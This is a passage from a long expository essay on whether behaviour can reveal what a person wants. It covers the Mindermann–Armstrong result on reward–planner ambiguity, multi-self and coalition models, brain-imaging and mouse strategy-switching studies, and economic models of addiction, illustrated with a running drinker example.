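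| Reward | Planner | What a helper who trusted the reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing is always better | Picks the better option on ordinary days, takes whatever is offered after a bad one | Keep drinks away |
| Drinking is always better | Picks the worse option on ordinary days, takes whatever is offered after a bad one | Supply drinks every evening |
| Drinking is better after a bad day, refusing is better otherwise | Always picks the better option | Supply drinks after bad days |
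| Refusing is better after a bad day, drinking is better otherwise | Always picks the worse option | Supply drinks on ordinary days |
| Nothing matters | Drinks after bad days, whatever the reward | Nothing |

The third row is a fully rational agent, the fourth a fully anti-rational one, and the fifth has an empty reward. All five make the same predictions, so a helper could choose the wrong row and never see a surprising action. Mindermann and Armstrong use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

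This ambiguity is worse than the familiar ones in IRL. Doubling every reward changes nothing important, and watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments removes much of the remaining doubt. The ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe for hyperbolic discounters arises even though the analyst knows the planner. When the planner is unknown, new environments may not help, because the agent's mistakes may differ in each one.

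### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Most of the rows look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simple theories to contrived ones. Mindermann and Armstrong test this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length $K$ of the shortest program that outputs a given description. Their argument has three steps.

First, they show that the degenerate pairs (the last three rows) are nearly as simple as any pair can be. A program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more instructions then turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for instance by attaching a reward of zero. If $p_\pi$ is the planner that always returns $\pi$, then every compatible pair $(p, R)$ satisfies

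$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of those extra instructions. The value of $c$ depends on the programming language, but it should be small in any language that handles basic operations briefly.

Second, they reverse the reward and the planner together. If a planner pursues a reward, the reversed planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel out, which is how the first row of the table gives the second. Reversing takes only a few symbols, so we cannot reliably use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

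The third step is the claim that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In anchoring experiments, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes those payments but doesn't show which part of each was a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong also point out that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so a particular judgement adds information that the behaviour lacks.

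They offer this last step only as a conjecture, and it is the weakest. If a person's behaviour really does come from wants passing through a flawed planner, a complicated pair could be the shortest way to generate it. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain the same machinery. But the first two steps would still hold, so the reasonable pair would be shorter by a few symbols at most, and a change of programming language could reverse the result.

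More data could not widen that margin either. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the problem with two versions of general relativity that make identical predictions. No observation will change their relative probability, but this is harmless because a physicist can use either. Two accounts of what the drinker wants can also make identical predictions, but they imply different ways of helping.

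### Coalitions as further ways to factor a policy

Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem concerns one reward and one planner. Extending it to coalitions is an inference, though a short one. A coalition model also splits a policy into parts, namely the rewards of $K$ subagents and a rule $F$ that combines them:

$$F(R_1, \ldots, R_K) = \pi$$

The rule that turns the subagents' rewards into behaviour might be a bargain, a rota or a contest of strength. The one-line proof applies again, because one possible rule ignores all the rewards and returns the observed policy $\pi$. If the analyst knows nothing about the rule, any number of subagents with any wants could have produced the behaviour.

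An analyst can also turn a subagent into a bias without changing any predictions. In Peysakhovich's model of the dieter, system 1's liking for donuts appears in the formula for the cost of self-control. If the analyst counts that liking as a second reward, the dieter is a coalition. If the analyst treats it as a fixed part of the planner, the dieter is one agent who wants kale but finds donuts hard to resist. The formula is the same either way, and behaviour cannot show whether the liking belongs to the planner or the reward. It therefore cannot show whether the dieter is one biased person or two conflicting subagents.

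Economists have reached similar conclusions by studying single choices. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler explain choices with several rankings, applying one to each menu. This method can explain any pattern of choice, for instance by using a separate ranking for each option, with that option at the top. The drinker then consists of one self who always wants a drink and another who never does, and the first takes over after bad days. But Kalai and colleagues also suggest a reading with one agent, whose ranking depends on information in the menu, much like the guest who was offered cocaine with the tea.

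Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* that even a fully specified theory of how the preferences of multiple selves combine typically has no testable implications unless the researcher limits the number of selves. They conclude that researchers need reliable information about that number.

Preferring models with fewer selves would not supply this information. One rational agent with a sufficiently detailed reward can account for any fully known policy, as in the third row of the table. A rule that penalised extra selves heavily enough would therefore always select one agent, whatever had produced the behaviour.

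In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, Green and Hojman explain choices as a compromise among conflicting preferences that a person holds at the same time. Several sets of preferences usually fit the same choices, so they characterise all of these sets and compute bounds on how much a change helps or harms the person. The bounds are useful if they are narrow, but they still depend on the assumed form of the compromise.

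### Assumptions that could narrow the choice

People routinely infer what others want, often with some success. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

One option is to build such assumptions into a realistic prior, as Chan and colleagues did when they gave their algorithm a short list of possible rewards. Mindermann and Armstrong also see promise in a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit biased behaviour. Such a prior would easily exclude the anti-rational drinker and the one who cares about nothing. It would be less useful for telling the first and third rows apart, since a drink after a bad day could be either a lapse or a sensible comfort.

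Asking the person what they want helps only if the analyst assumes that the answer is true, because the policy in the theorem already covers everything the person does, including what they say. Armstrong's posts about a poker player called Alice show why that assumption can fail. In *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, Alice holds a very strong hand against Bob, who has been playing with great confidence. She can call or fold. She may want his money, or she may want to lose so that he will be in a good mood and more receptive to her advances.

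| | Alice expects to win | Alice expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants money | Call | Fold |
| Alice wants Bob | Fold | Call |

If she calls, an observer learns something about her belief and desire combined, but nothing about either separately. She also has good reasons to lie about both.

Some statements deserve more trust than others. Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* contrasts a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer with an insecurely employed worker speaking on stage in front of the whole office. Choosing whom to trust and when is itself a normative assumption. For the drinker, it includes choosing between what they say at breakfast and what they say at nine in the evening.

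Readers of the poker example objected that Alice's motives would become clear if one watched her longer, for instance when Bob flirts with her or when she glimpses his cards. Armstrong replies in *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice* that such clues work only because people already interpret one another in similar ways. In principle, an agent could love Bob and still behave exactly like a money-lover in every situation, though it wouldn't be human as people normally understand humans.

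Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because an analyst could extract the assumptions that people already use, such as that being drunk makes someone less rational. A commenter objected that those assumptions are no easier to identify than the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed, but he thinks both can be found by examining how people's minds represent situations as better or worse.

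Shared assumptions might be enough to choose the unit for many everyday purposes, since people usually treat one body as one agent. They seem less helpful with addiction, where people readily talk about both someone's bad choices and a craving that took over.

### Looking inside the algorithm

The theorem applies to behaviour, so evidence about what produces the behaviour can escape it. Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* gives Alice an explicit algorithm. It computes

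$$P_{\text{win}} = a\,h_1 + (1-a)\,h_2$$

where $h_1$ estimates her chances from the cards, $h_2$ estimates them from Bob's manner, and $a$ sets how much each one counts. Suppose $h_1$ is 0.95 and $h_2$ is 0.2. One version of Alice uses only the cards ($a = 1$) and calls if $P_{\text{win}}$ is above 0.5. Another uses only Bob's manner ($a = 0$) and calls if $P_{\text{win}}$ is below 0.5. Both call, but the first seems to be trying to win and the second to lose.

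This reading depends on the labels, because $h_2$ is only a number that changes with how confident Bob looks. If Alice thought Bob was a skilled bluffer, the same number could mean that she expected a weak hand. Armstrong suggests evidence that would support the original label, such as $h_2$ updating in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards.

The purpose of one part may also depend on the rest of the system. In Armstrong's *Preferences in subpieces of hierarchical systems*, a robot has to move an object into storage, and one of its subroutines turns on a radio before gripping another object that is in the way. Turning on the radio is inefficient if a higher level of the program counts the steps used, but the subroutine is working well if a higher level has the goal of turning the radio on. Armstrong accepts that several goals might still be possible even given this kind of structure.

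An analyst studying a person has no labelled program to read. Commenting on another of Armstrong's posts, Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect brain model would help without a function that turned its state into beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong suggests that brain scans could partly bridge this gap. Neuroscientists have tried to use scans on a question closely related to the choice of unit.

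### One valuation system or two

McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004), in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, scanned the brains of 14 people while they chose between a smaller sum, available that day, in two weeks or in a month, and a larger, later one. Several regions, including the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the options was immediate. A second group, in the lateral prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex, was active whatever the delay. When people chose the later sum, activity in this second group was higher relative to the first group. The researchers concluded that an impatient system and a more patient one both contribute to such choices, much as in a planner and doer model.

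However, people usually value money available today more than the same amount later. At a hyperbolic discount rate of 0.02 per day, \$20 in two weeks is worth the same to a person as \$15.63 today. A single system that tracked value would therefore also be more active when an option was immediate.

In *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, Kable and Glimcher (2007) scanned ten people while they chose between \$20 immediately and a larger sum after a delay of between six hours and 180 days. They estimated a discount curve from each person's choices and used it to calculate what each delayed sum was worth to that person. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex followed this subjective value. If those regions had belonged to a system that responded only to immediate rewards, their activity should have fallen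 much more steeply with delay than the value estimated from the person's choices.

Both samples were very small, but later evidence has mostly favoured a common value signal. In 2010, Kable and Glimcher reported that activity in the same regions tracked the value of both immediate and delayed rewards, and did not depend on whether an immediate reward was present. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 imaging studies and found that the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded to the subjective value of both money and other rewards such as food.

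Other studies support a separate role for the lateral prefrontal cortex. Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, scanned 37 dieters as they chose foods. The value signal reflected both health and taste in dieters who controlled themselves, but mainly taste in those who didn't, and the lateral prefrontal cortex appeared to adjust the signal. Figner and colleagues (2010), in *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice*, disrupted the left side of this region with magnetic stimulation. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but their ratings of the rewards' attractiveness didn't change.

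These findings count against the claim that one system values immediate rewards and another values delayed ones. They don't show that a person is a single agent, because a common signal could result from a bargain between parts, just as a couple with opposed tastes can produce one shopping list. The prefrontal cortex's influence doesn't show that it is a second agent, either. It could have aims of its own, or it could help a single agent take long-term aims into account. To choose between these readings, a researcher would still need to decide what a brain region must do to count as having preferences.

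## What data can tell a noisy individual from a coalition

Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem applies to an analyst who assumes nothing about how wants turn into actions. Most analysts, however, assume that the chooser roughly follows the Boltzmann rule, that tastes stay fixed unless the model specifies how they change, and that there are only a few selves. Under these assumptions, the noisy-individual and coalition models predict different patterns of choices.

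### Runs of drinking evenings

If the 32 acceptances are independent noise, the chance of a drink tonight is 0.32 whatever happened last night. In the Markov version of the example, control tends to persist, and the craving self stays in charge the next evening with probability 0.65. If that probability is 0.8 instead, the planner must give way with probability 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.086, to keep the long-run shares at 70% and 30%.

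A drink is strong evidence that the craving self was in charge:

$$P(\text{craving} \mid \text{drank}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.32} \approx 0.89$$

The craving self is then in charge the next evening with probability 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.086, or about 0.72, so the chance of another drink is 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.05, or about 0.70. After a refusal, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.10 that the craving self is in charge the next evening, and the chance of a drink is about 0.14. A record of 100 evenings is long enough to show this gap of 56 percentage points, which is more than five times the typical sampling error.

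This pattern rules out independent noise, but it doesn't establish a second self. One person could produce the same two figures, as with the mild habit in the earlier version. If drinking causes withdrawal that another drink relieves, it is enough for the person to value accepting at +0.85 after a drinking evening and −1.80 after an abstaining one.

Again, only longer runs of evenings can separate the two models. The withdrawal model predicts a 0.70 chance of drinking on the evening after any drinking evening, while the switching model predicts 0.76 if the evening before that was also a drinking evening and 0.57 if it wasn't. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 700 evenings, and most of the difference would disappear if withdrawal depended on the last two evenings. If withdrawal comes and goes by itself, with the same probabilities as the craving self, no record, however long,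 can separate the models.

An experiment in which a friend cancels the offer on randomly chosen evenings would help more than a longer diary. After a cancellation, the switching model predicts a drink the next evening with probability 0.32, because a random cancellation gives no evidence about which self was in charge. The withdrawal model predicts 0.14, because the person didn't drink. But the experiment tests only whether drinking causes more drinking, and a model in which each drink reactivates a craving self would also predict 0.14.

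A single agent can produce serially dependent choices. In *Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making*, Beron, Neufeld and colleagues (2022) trained thirsty mice to choose between two options whose chances of reward changed over time. The mice based each choice on their recent actions and outcomes, which is a sensible policy for one animal in a changing world.

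### Lapses that come in runs

In perceptual experiments, trained animals sometimes err even when the evidence is unmistakable. These errors, called lapses, can occur on 10–20% of trials in rodents. The classic model treats lapses as independent noise, with the animal equally likely to be inattentive on every trial.

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, compared this model with one in which strategies persist. Their main dataset came from 37 mice that turned a wheel to show which side of a screen a striped pattern was on. In hidden state $k$, the probability of choosing right is

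$$P(\text{right} \mid x, k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_k \cdot x}}$$

The inputs $x$ are the pattern's contrast and side, a constant that captures any side bias, the previous choice, and the previous pattern's side. Each state has its own weights $w_k$, and a table gives the probability of moving between states. The classic lapse model is a special case with two states, where choices in one state don't depend on the pattern and the next state doesn't depend on the current one.

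A model with three states predicted withheld sessions better than the lapse model for all 37 mice. Its predictions of individual choices were 2.8% more accurate on average. In the engaged state, a mouse's choices followed the pattern closely, and in the two biased states they usually favoured the left or the right. The median mouse stayed in the engaged state for 24 trials at a time and in each biased state for 12 or 13. A lapse model with a 20% lapse rate predicts runs of lapses averaging only 1.25 trials. One mouse with an overall accuracy of 80% reached 90% when engaged and about 60% in the biased states.

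The usual summary of such data is a curve showing choices at each strength of evidence, and this curve can look the same under both models. Similarly, an acceptance rate of 32% doesn't show whether the drinking evenings came in runs.

The states might have been an artificial division of a gradual change, so Ashwood and colleagues also fitted a model whose weights drift. It predicted worse than the model with discrete states for all 37 mice. On simulated data with gradual drift, the two models scored about equally, so the comparison doesn't automatically favour abrupt switches. Response times, which neither model had used, also differed between engaged and biased states in every mouse.

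There is less evidence from people. In an experiment where 27 people judged which of two displays of moving dots was more coherent, a model with two or three states beat the lapse model for 24 of them. The average gain was enough to make a sequence of 500 choices about 90 times more probable than under the lapse model. But people followed the evidence fairly well in both states of the two-state model, and the states differed mainly in which answer people leaned towards. Enwereuzor (2024) pointed out in *A GLM-HMM deep dive* that this was the paper's only human dataset and asked whether the finding would replicate more broadly in people.

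As with the mice that chose between two spouts, the states may differ only in strategy, since every correct answer earned water. Even the biased states may be useful. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (2025) found that mice favored strategies biased toward the side where the pattern was appearing more often, and performed well by doing so. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* (Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues, 2021) offers another one-agent account. When the reward for one action changed, rats changed only their lapses involving that action. This suggests that the rats were exploring an uncertain option, since inattention should have affected lapses for both actions.

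### Shifting control without changing payoffs

The surcharge on drinks in the earlier example changed the value of accepting one. The opposite test keeps the drink, its price and the next morning the same, and changes something that might affect which subagent decides, such as tiredness.

If tiredness only makes a single agent noisier, acceptance rises from 32% towards at most 50%, because under the Boltzmann rule a person who prefers to refuse never accepts more than half the time. In the switching model, if tiredness puts the craving self in charge on 70% of evenings, acceptance rises to 68%. An acceptance rate well above half would therefore rule out extra noise as the whole explanation, but it could still come from one person who looks less far ahead when tired or values a drink more after a hard day.

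The magnetic stimulation study by Figner and colleagues had this form. *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* (Priestley, Chiew and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to switching between states. Four monkeys could pursue or pass up a series of possible rewards. A model with two states, differing only in the monkey's general readiness to pursue, fitted all four monkeys better than a one-state model. It also reproduced their tendency to repeat decisions. Using ultrasound to disrupt a part of the brainstem that supplies serotonin disturbed the transitions between states.

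In a study of 54 mice, Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues (2026) found that switching off parts of the cortex tended to increase side bias when a mouse was engaged and to reduce it when the mouse was in a biased state (*Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions*).

These interventions are good evidence that the inferred states correspond to something in the animal, but weaker evidence that the animal is a coalition. The monkeys were more motivated when rewards had recently been plentiful, which Priestley and colleagues interpret as an animal adjusting its effort to its surroundings.

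### Plans, reversals and commitment

Noise alone can make people depart from their plans. Suppose the drinker states a plan at breakfast and can revise it in the evening. If both choices are independent draws with the same 32% chance of accepting, the person plans to refuse and then accepts on 0.68 × 0.32, or 22%, of days, and plans to accept and then refuses equally often. If instead the planner always sets the breakfast plan and the evenings go as before, the first reversal happens on 30% of days and the second on 3%. Reversals that run mostly in one direction are therefore evidence against independent noise, although hyperbolic discounting and two systems acting together can also produce them.

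Researchers have run experiments that record a plan and then let people revise it, but *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2023) calls such experiments notoriously difficult to implement. The paper examines what an analyst can infer from actions when the plans are hidden.

Suppose two bars both serve cola. On Friday only the first also has whisky, and the drinker has cola at the second. On Saturday only the second also has whisky, and the drinker has cola at the first. A naive agent wouldn't do this, because Friday's choice would mean they preferred cola at the second bar to everything at the first, including cola, and Saturday's would mean the reverse. A sophisticated agent could do it to avoid whisky that they would otherwise drink.

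The general test compares what the person kept available with what they passed up. Let $B^k$ be all the combinations of an early and a later choice available on occasion $k$, and $B^k(x_1^k)$ those still open after the early choice $x_1^k$. The data refute the naive model if, for some set of occasions $S$,

$$\bigcup_{k \in S} B^k(x_1^k) \subseteq \bigcup_{k \in S} \big(B^k \setminus B^k(x_1^k)\big)$$

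In other words, the person passed up every combination that they kept open, on at least one of the same occasions.

A different record refutes the sophisticated model. Both bars now serve ordinary beer, and the first also has alcohol-free beer on Friday, the second on Saturday. Each night the drinker goes to the bar with alcohol-free beer but orders ordinary beer. A naive agent may do this because it plans to drink alcohol-free beer, then changes its mind at the bar. A sophisticated agent would know that it would order ordinary beer at either bar, so its choices would reveal opposite preferences between the bars on the two nights.

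Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that when the early choice differs on every occasion, conditions of these two kinds capture everything the naive and sophisticated models imply. They also find that extra periods hardly matter for the sophisticated model. If several successive selves can explain such data, so can a first self and one shared set of later preferences, which means the data can't show that there are more than two selves. The tests make no allowance for noise. Someone who chose bars by tossing a coin would avoid the whisky on both nights one weekend in four, so an analyst would need data from many weekends.

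Survey data are harder to use because they usually contain one stream of spending per person. A test by Blow, Browning and Crawford checks whether that stream meets the marginal conditions for a sophisticated consumer who gives all future utility an extra discount. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that the test is too lenient, because every pattern of spending passes it when interest rates are positive and falling. In one example that passes, the consumer's spending locally minimises what the first self was trying to maximise.

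Paying for commitment is more direct evidence, and economists often look for it as decisive proof. But a noisy individual who knows about their own errors might also pay. If accepting is worth −0.75 to them, as the single-agent model estimates, errors on 32% of evenings lose them an average of 0.24 units of utility per evening, so removing the offer is worth up to that much. The planner, who values accepting at −2.94, loses 0.94 per evening and would pay almost four times as much. How much someone pays is therefore more informative than whether they pay, although the analyst needs a separate way of converting money into utility. A lack of demand for commitment proves little, because a naive person sees no need for it, and a craving self may be in charge when commitment is offered. Trials with people who want to stop drinking or smoking face both problems.

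### How many rankings a set of menus requires

Adding an option to a menu can also reveal conflict. Fudenberg and Levine's dieter, for example, switched from fruit to a biscuit when cake was added. An obvious way to count the selves behind such switches is to count the rankings needed to explain them. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) counts the fewest rankings such that every choice is the best available option according to at least one of them.

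They prove that $N - 1$ rankings can explain any choices from menus drawn from $N$ options. The proof starts with an option $b$ that the person does not choose when everything is available. Each other option gets a ranking that puts it first and $b$ second. If the person chooses an option other than $b$, the ranking that puts that option first explains the choice. If they choose $b$, some other option must be missing from the menu, and that option's ranking puts $b$ first among those available.

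There are 24 possible ways to choose one drink from every menu of two or three drawn from tea, beer and wine. A single ranking can explain six of these patterns, and each of the other 18 needs only two rankings, so choices among three drinks cannot refute a model in which either of two selves may govern each menu. Larger sets of options can test the model, because as the number of options $N$ grows, almost all patterns of choice need the full $N - 1$ rankings. If two rankings explained someone's choices among 20 drinks, that would be a striking success for the two-self model.

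However, the minimum number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices is a poor count of their selves. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows one simple rule, perhaps because they think the cheapest is undrinkable, but explaining their choices among $N$ wines takes $\log_2 N$ rankings, or four for a list of 16. Explaining a voter who always picks the median of $N$ candidates takes more than $N - 6\sqrt{N}$ rankings, which is over 40 for 100 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed considerations, balanced in every choice, might explain the voter better. Their method assumes that one ranking governs each choice, so it can greatly overstate the number of selves when the selves compromise.

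In *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2012) allow selves to compromise. Their models use a rule that combines the selves' utility functions and may weigh them differently on different menus. If rescaling a self's utility doesn't affect the rule, then apart from special cases, five selves per "mistake" in the record are enough, by their measure of mistakes. Twenty selves can therefore fit almost any record with up to four mistakes. To refute a coalition model, an analyst has to limit the number of selves in advance, as Ambrus and Rozen later stressed, and collect a record with more mistakes than that many selves can fit.

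A single chooser can also produce menu effects. In the model of Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017), the set of options affects how large the differences in value are relative to random error. For example, if adding cake halved these differences, a person who had picked fruit over a biscuit 88% of the time would pick fruit in 73% of the cases where they took one of the two. But if the model shrinks all the values on a menu by the same factor, fruit would still be chosen more often than the biscuit, so a reversal would need another explanation.

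People tend to favour middling options and options that are clearly better than another on the menu. In *Reason-based choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz explain both effects as the outcome of bargaining among a person's selves. The same choices could also come from a single agent who learns something from the menu, and checking this requires information about what the person believed.

### Choosing the number of selves

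Analysts usually choose the number of selves by comparing models on choices withheld from the fitting. Ashwood and colleagues measure the gain in bits per trial:

$$\frac{L_{\text{test}} - L_0}{n \ln 2}$$

Here $L_{\text{test}}$ is the log probability the model gives to $n$ withheld choices, and $L_0$ is the same quantity for a coin weighted to match the animal's overall preference for one side. Each additional bit doubles the probability of the withheld data.

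In the drinker example, if the analyst already knew each model's parameters, the withdrawal model would gain about 0.22 bits per evening over independent noise, so about 20 withheld evenings would favour it by about 20 to 1. The switching model, which produced the record, would gain only about 0.01 bits more per evening than the withdrawal model, so reaching the same odds between those two would take about 400 withheld evenings.

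Penalties for extra parameters can make this worse. The Bayesian information criterion deducts half the logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter, which is 3.3 bits with 100 evenings. The switching model has two more parameters than the withdrawal model, so its penalty is 6.6 bits larger, while its fit is only about 1 bit better. With fewer than about 900 evenings, the criterion would favor one agent with withdrawal, even though two selves produced the record. It would easily rule out independent noise.

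The difficulty of the test also depends on which data the analyst withholds. If a withheld evening falls between two drinking evenings, the analyst can infer from them who was probably in charge. Withholding whole weeks is a harder test, and Ashwood and colleagues withheld whole sessions for most of their comparisons.

Another difficulty is label switching. Swapping the names of two selves leaves the likelihood unchanged, so "self 1" may be the planner in one fit and the craving self in another. Averaging over both labellings would give each self an acceptance rate of 50%, which describes neither. Ashwood and colleagues first fitted one model to all the mice together from 20 starting points, then started each mouse's own fit from the best result. This keeps the labels aligned, but it may make the mice look more alike, because the fitting method can settle on a solution near its starting point.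 Hulsey and colleagues instead fitted each mouse separately in *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, as Enwereuzor describes.

These models need a lot of data even for simple choices. Ashwood and colleagues used simulations to find how many trials they needed to recover known parameters. They required at least 3,000 trials per mouse in the wheel task and 12,000 in a second task, where the states were less distinct. Adding a fourth and fifth state slightly improved predictions for the wheel task, but the team used three because these were easier to interpret, much as researchers did in the labyrinth studies.

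Success on withheld data may not even settle how choices arise within each state. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* (2026) compared two switching models of rats, one using a weighted sum of inputs and the other a gradual accumulation of evidence. They found similar states and predicted choices about equally well. Households offer another kind of evidence, since economists can use rank tests on spending data to estimate how many members take part in decisions. For a single person, the most informative patterns come from changing one circumstance at a time:

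| Pattern | Models it rules out | Models it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| A drink is much more likely after a drinking evening | Independent noise; selves that take charge at random each evening | Persistent selves; one agent with a habit, withdrawal or changing attention |
| After a randomly cancelled offer, the next evening's acceptance rate stays at its average | A habit or withdrawal that depends on last night's drink | Selves that take turns regardless of drinking; one agent with moods that drinking doesn't affect |
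| Plans to refuse fail much more often than plans to accept | One agent with stable preferences and independent noise | Hyperbolic discounting; two systems acting together; a planner who speaks at breakfast |
| The person repeatedly goes wherever the temptation is absent | Naive agents; one fixed ranking of outcomes | Sophisticated agents; a planner with doers; one agent with a cost of self-control |
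| The person repeatedly goes wherever the healthier option is and never takes it | Sophisticated agents; one fixed ranking of outcomes | Naive agents |
| The person pays more for commitment than the single-agent estimate of their errors can justify | Naive agents; the noisy individual inferred from the record | Sophisticated agents; a planner; one agent with a cost of self-control |
| A new option changes which of the old options is more popular | The Boltzmann rule with fixed values; errors that depend on the menu but shrink all values equally | Selves that bargain; one agent with a cost of self-control; one agent who learns from the menu |
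| Tiredness raises acceptance well above 50% with payoffs unchanged | One agent who only becomes noisier | A shift in control between selves; one agent who looks less far ahead |

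## Addiction against long-term plans: five models of the same conduct

In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely, and 41% stopped for at least a day while trying to, according to figures that Bernheim and Rangel (2005) cite in *From neuroscience to public policy*. Only 4.7% stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Some people also pay for ways to stop themselves, such as locked clinics or disulfiram, a drug that makes them feel ill if they drink. Five models can account for much of this conduct, but they differ on what the smoker or drinker wants.

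### A consistent plan to smoke

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claim that even strong addictions usually follow a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. In their model, utility $u(y,c,S)$ depends on ordinary goods $y$, on consumption $c$ of the addictive good, and on a stock $S$ of past consumption. Smoking adds to the stock, which fades at a rate $d$:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c - dS$$

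The person chooses a path of consumption to maximise

$$\int_0^T e^{-\sigma t}\, u\big(y(t),c(t),S(t)\big)\,dt$$

where $\sigma$ measures impatience. A larger stock of past smoking lowers utility, so the full price of a cigarette is the shop price plus the value of the harm it will do later. But a larger stock can also make the next cigarette more appealing. Let $m$ measure how strongly the stock raises this appeal, and $n$ how quickly the harm from extra smoking grows as the stock grows. In the simplest version of the model, past smoking increases present smoking if

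$$(\sigma + 2d)\,m > n$$

With $m = 1$, $n = 0.5$ and $d = 0.2$, a patient person with $\sigma = 0.05$ doesn't meet this condition ($0.45 < 0.5$), but an impatient one with $\sigma = 0.2$ does ($0.6 > 0.5$). The same cigarettes can therefore be addictive for one person and not for another.

If the effect is strong enough, people whose stock is above a threshold smoke more and more, while people below it drift towards abstinence. A stressful period can push someone over the threshold permanently.

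On this account, the smoker wants to smoke, given the price, the harm and their own history. "I want to stop" would have to mean something else, such as "I wish stopping were easier." Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people may become addicted because a divorce or a death has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier without the drug. Gruber and Köszegi (2001) point out in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* that the model justifies taxing cigarettes only for the harm smokers do to other people.

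### Random error

The Boltzmann rule treats the drinker's 32 acceptances in 100 evenings as slips by someone who values accepting at −0.75. If the slips don't reflect a preference, anything that makes them rarer helps. A one-unit surcharge, with the revenue returned to drinkers as a lump sum, would cut the average loss per evening from 0.24 to 0.11.

This model can't explain heavy smokers who say they want to stop. Random error can't make a smoker who prefers to refuse accept more than half the cigarettes offered. If someone accepts 95 out of every 100, the analyst would have to infer that they want to smoke and dismiss what they say.

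### Mistakes set off by cues

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, propose that addicts' drug use is often a mistake, that experience with a drug makes them sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and that they know this and try to manage it.

The theory relies on dopamine experiments in which monkeys saw a cue a few seconds before receiving a reward. At first their dopamine system responded to the reward, but after training it responded to the cue, in proportion to the reward that usually followed. Bernheim and Rangel interpret this system as a fast mechanism for forecasting pleasure. Addictive drugs trigger dopamine directly, so the mechanism learns to forecast far more pleasure than the drug delivers. Slower reasoning can override the resulting impulse, but not always.

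In the model, a person in a "cold" mode chooses the best option, taking possible lapses into account. In a "hot" mode, the person always uses the drug. Let $H(s,a)$ be the probability of entering the hot mode, given the strength of the addiction $s$ and a lifestyle $a$, and let $x$ be 1 if the person would use in the cold mode and 0 if not. Then

$$P(\text{use}) = H(s,a) + \big(1 - H(s,a)\big)\,x$$

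If the drinker would always refuse in the cold mode, all 32 acceptances are mistakes, and we can't infer from their number how bad a drink is for the person. Lifestyle choices are more informative. Suppose going to a bar raises the chance of a hot mode from 0.1 to 0.4, and each mistaken drink lowers the person's welfare by 2.94 units. The extra risk lowers expected welfare by 0.88 units, so someone who goes anyway must value the company at least that much.

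Bernheim and Rangel insist that the two forecasting processes are not two selves or two sets of preferences. They contrast their model with George Loewenstein's, in which the hot mode applies a "false" utility function. But a hot mode that always drinks and a craving self that always wants to drink would behave identically, so the case for a single agent depends on evidence about the brain. The most relevant experiments separate wanting from liking. Injecting amphetamine into part of the dopamine system made rats seek a reward more without making them enjoy it more.

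Addicts in the hot mode use the drug whatever its price, so a tax takes their money without protecting them. Bernheim and Rangel therefore warn that taxes can be counterproductive, and prefer limits on advertising, messages that counteract cues, and help with self-regulation. Their 2002 paper, *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, goes further and identifies circumstances in which subsidising a drug is optimal even though people use too much of it.

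That earlier paper also criticised rival theories for assuming that past use increases the utility of each new dose, when the high tends to fade. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the model in the 2005 paper also assumes that the boost from the drug grows with addiction.

### Present bias

Gruber and Köszegi keep Becker and Murphy's stock of past consumption but change how the person values the future. At time $t$, the person maximises

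$$U_t + b\sum_{i=1}^{T-t} \gamma^i\, U_{t+i}$$

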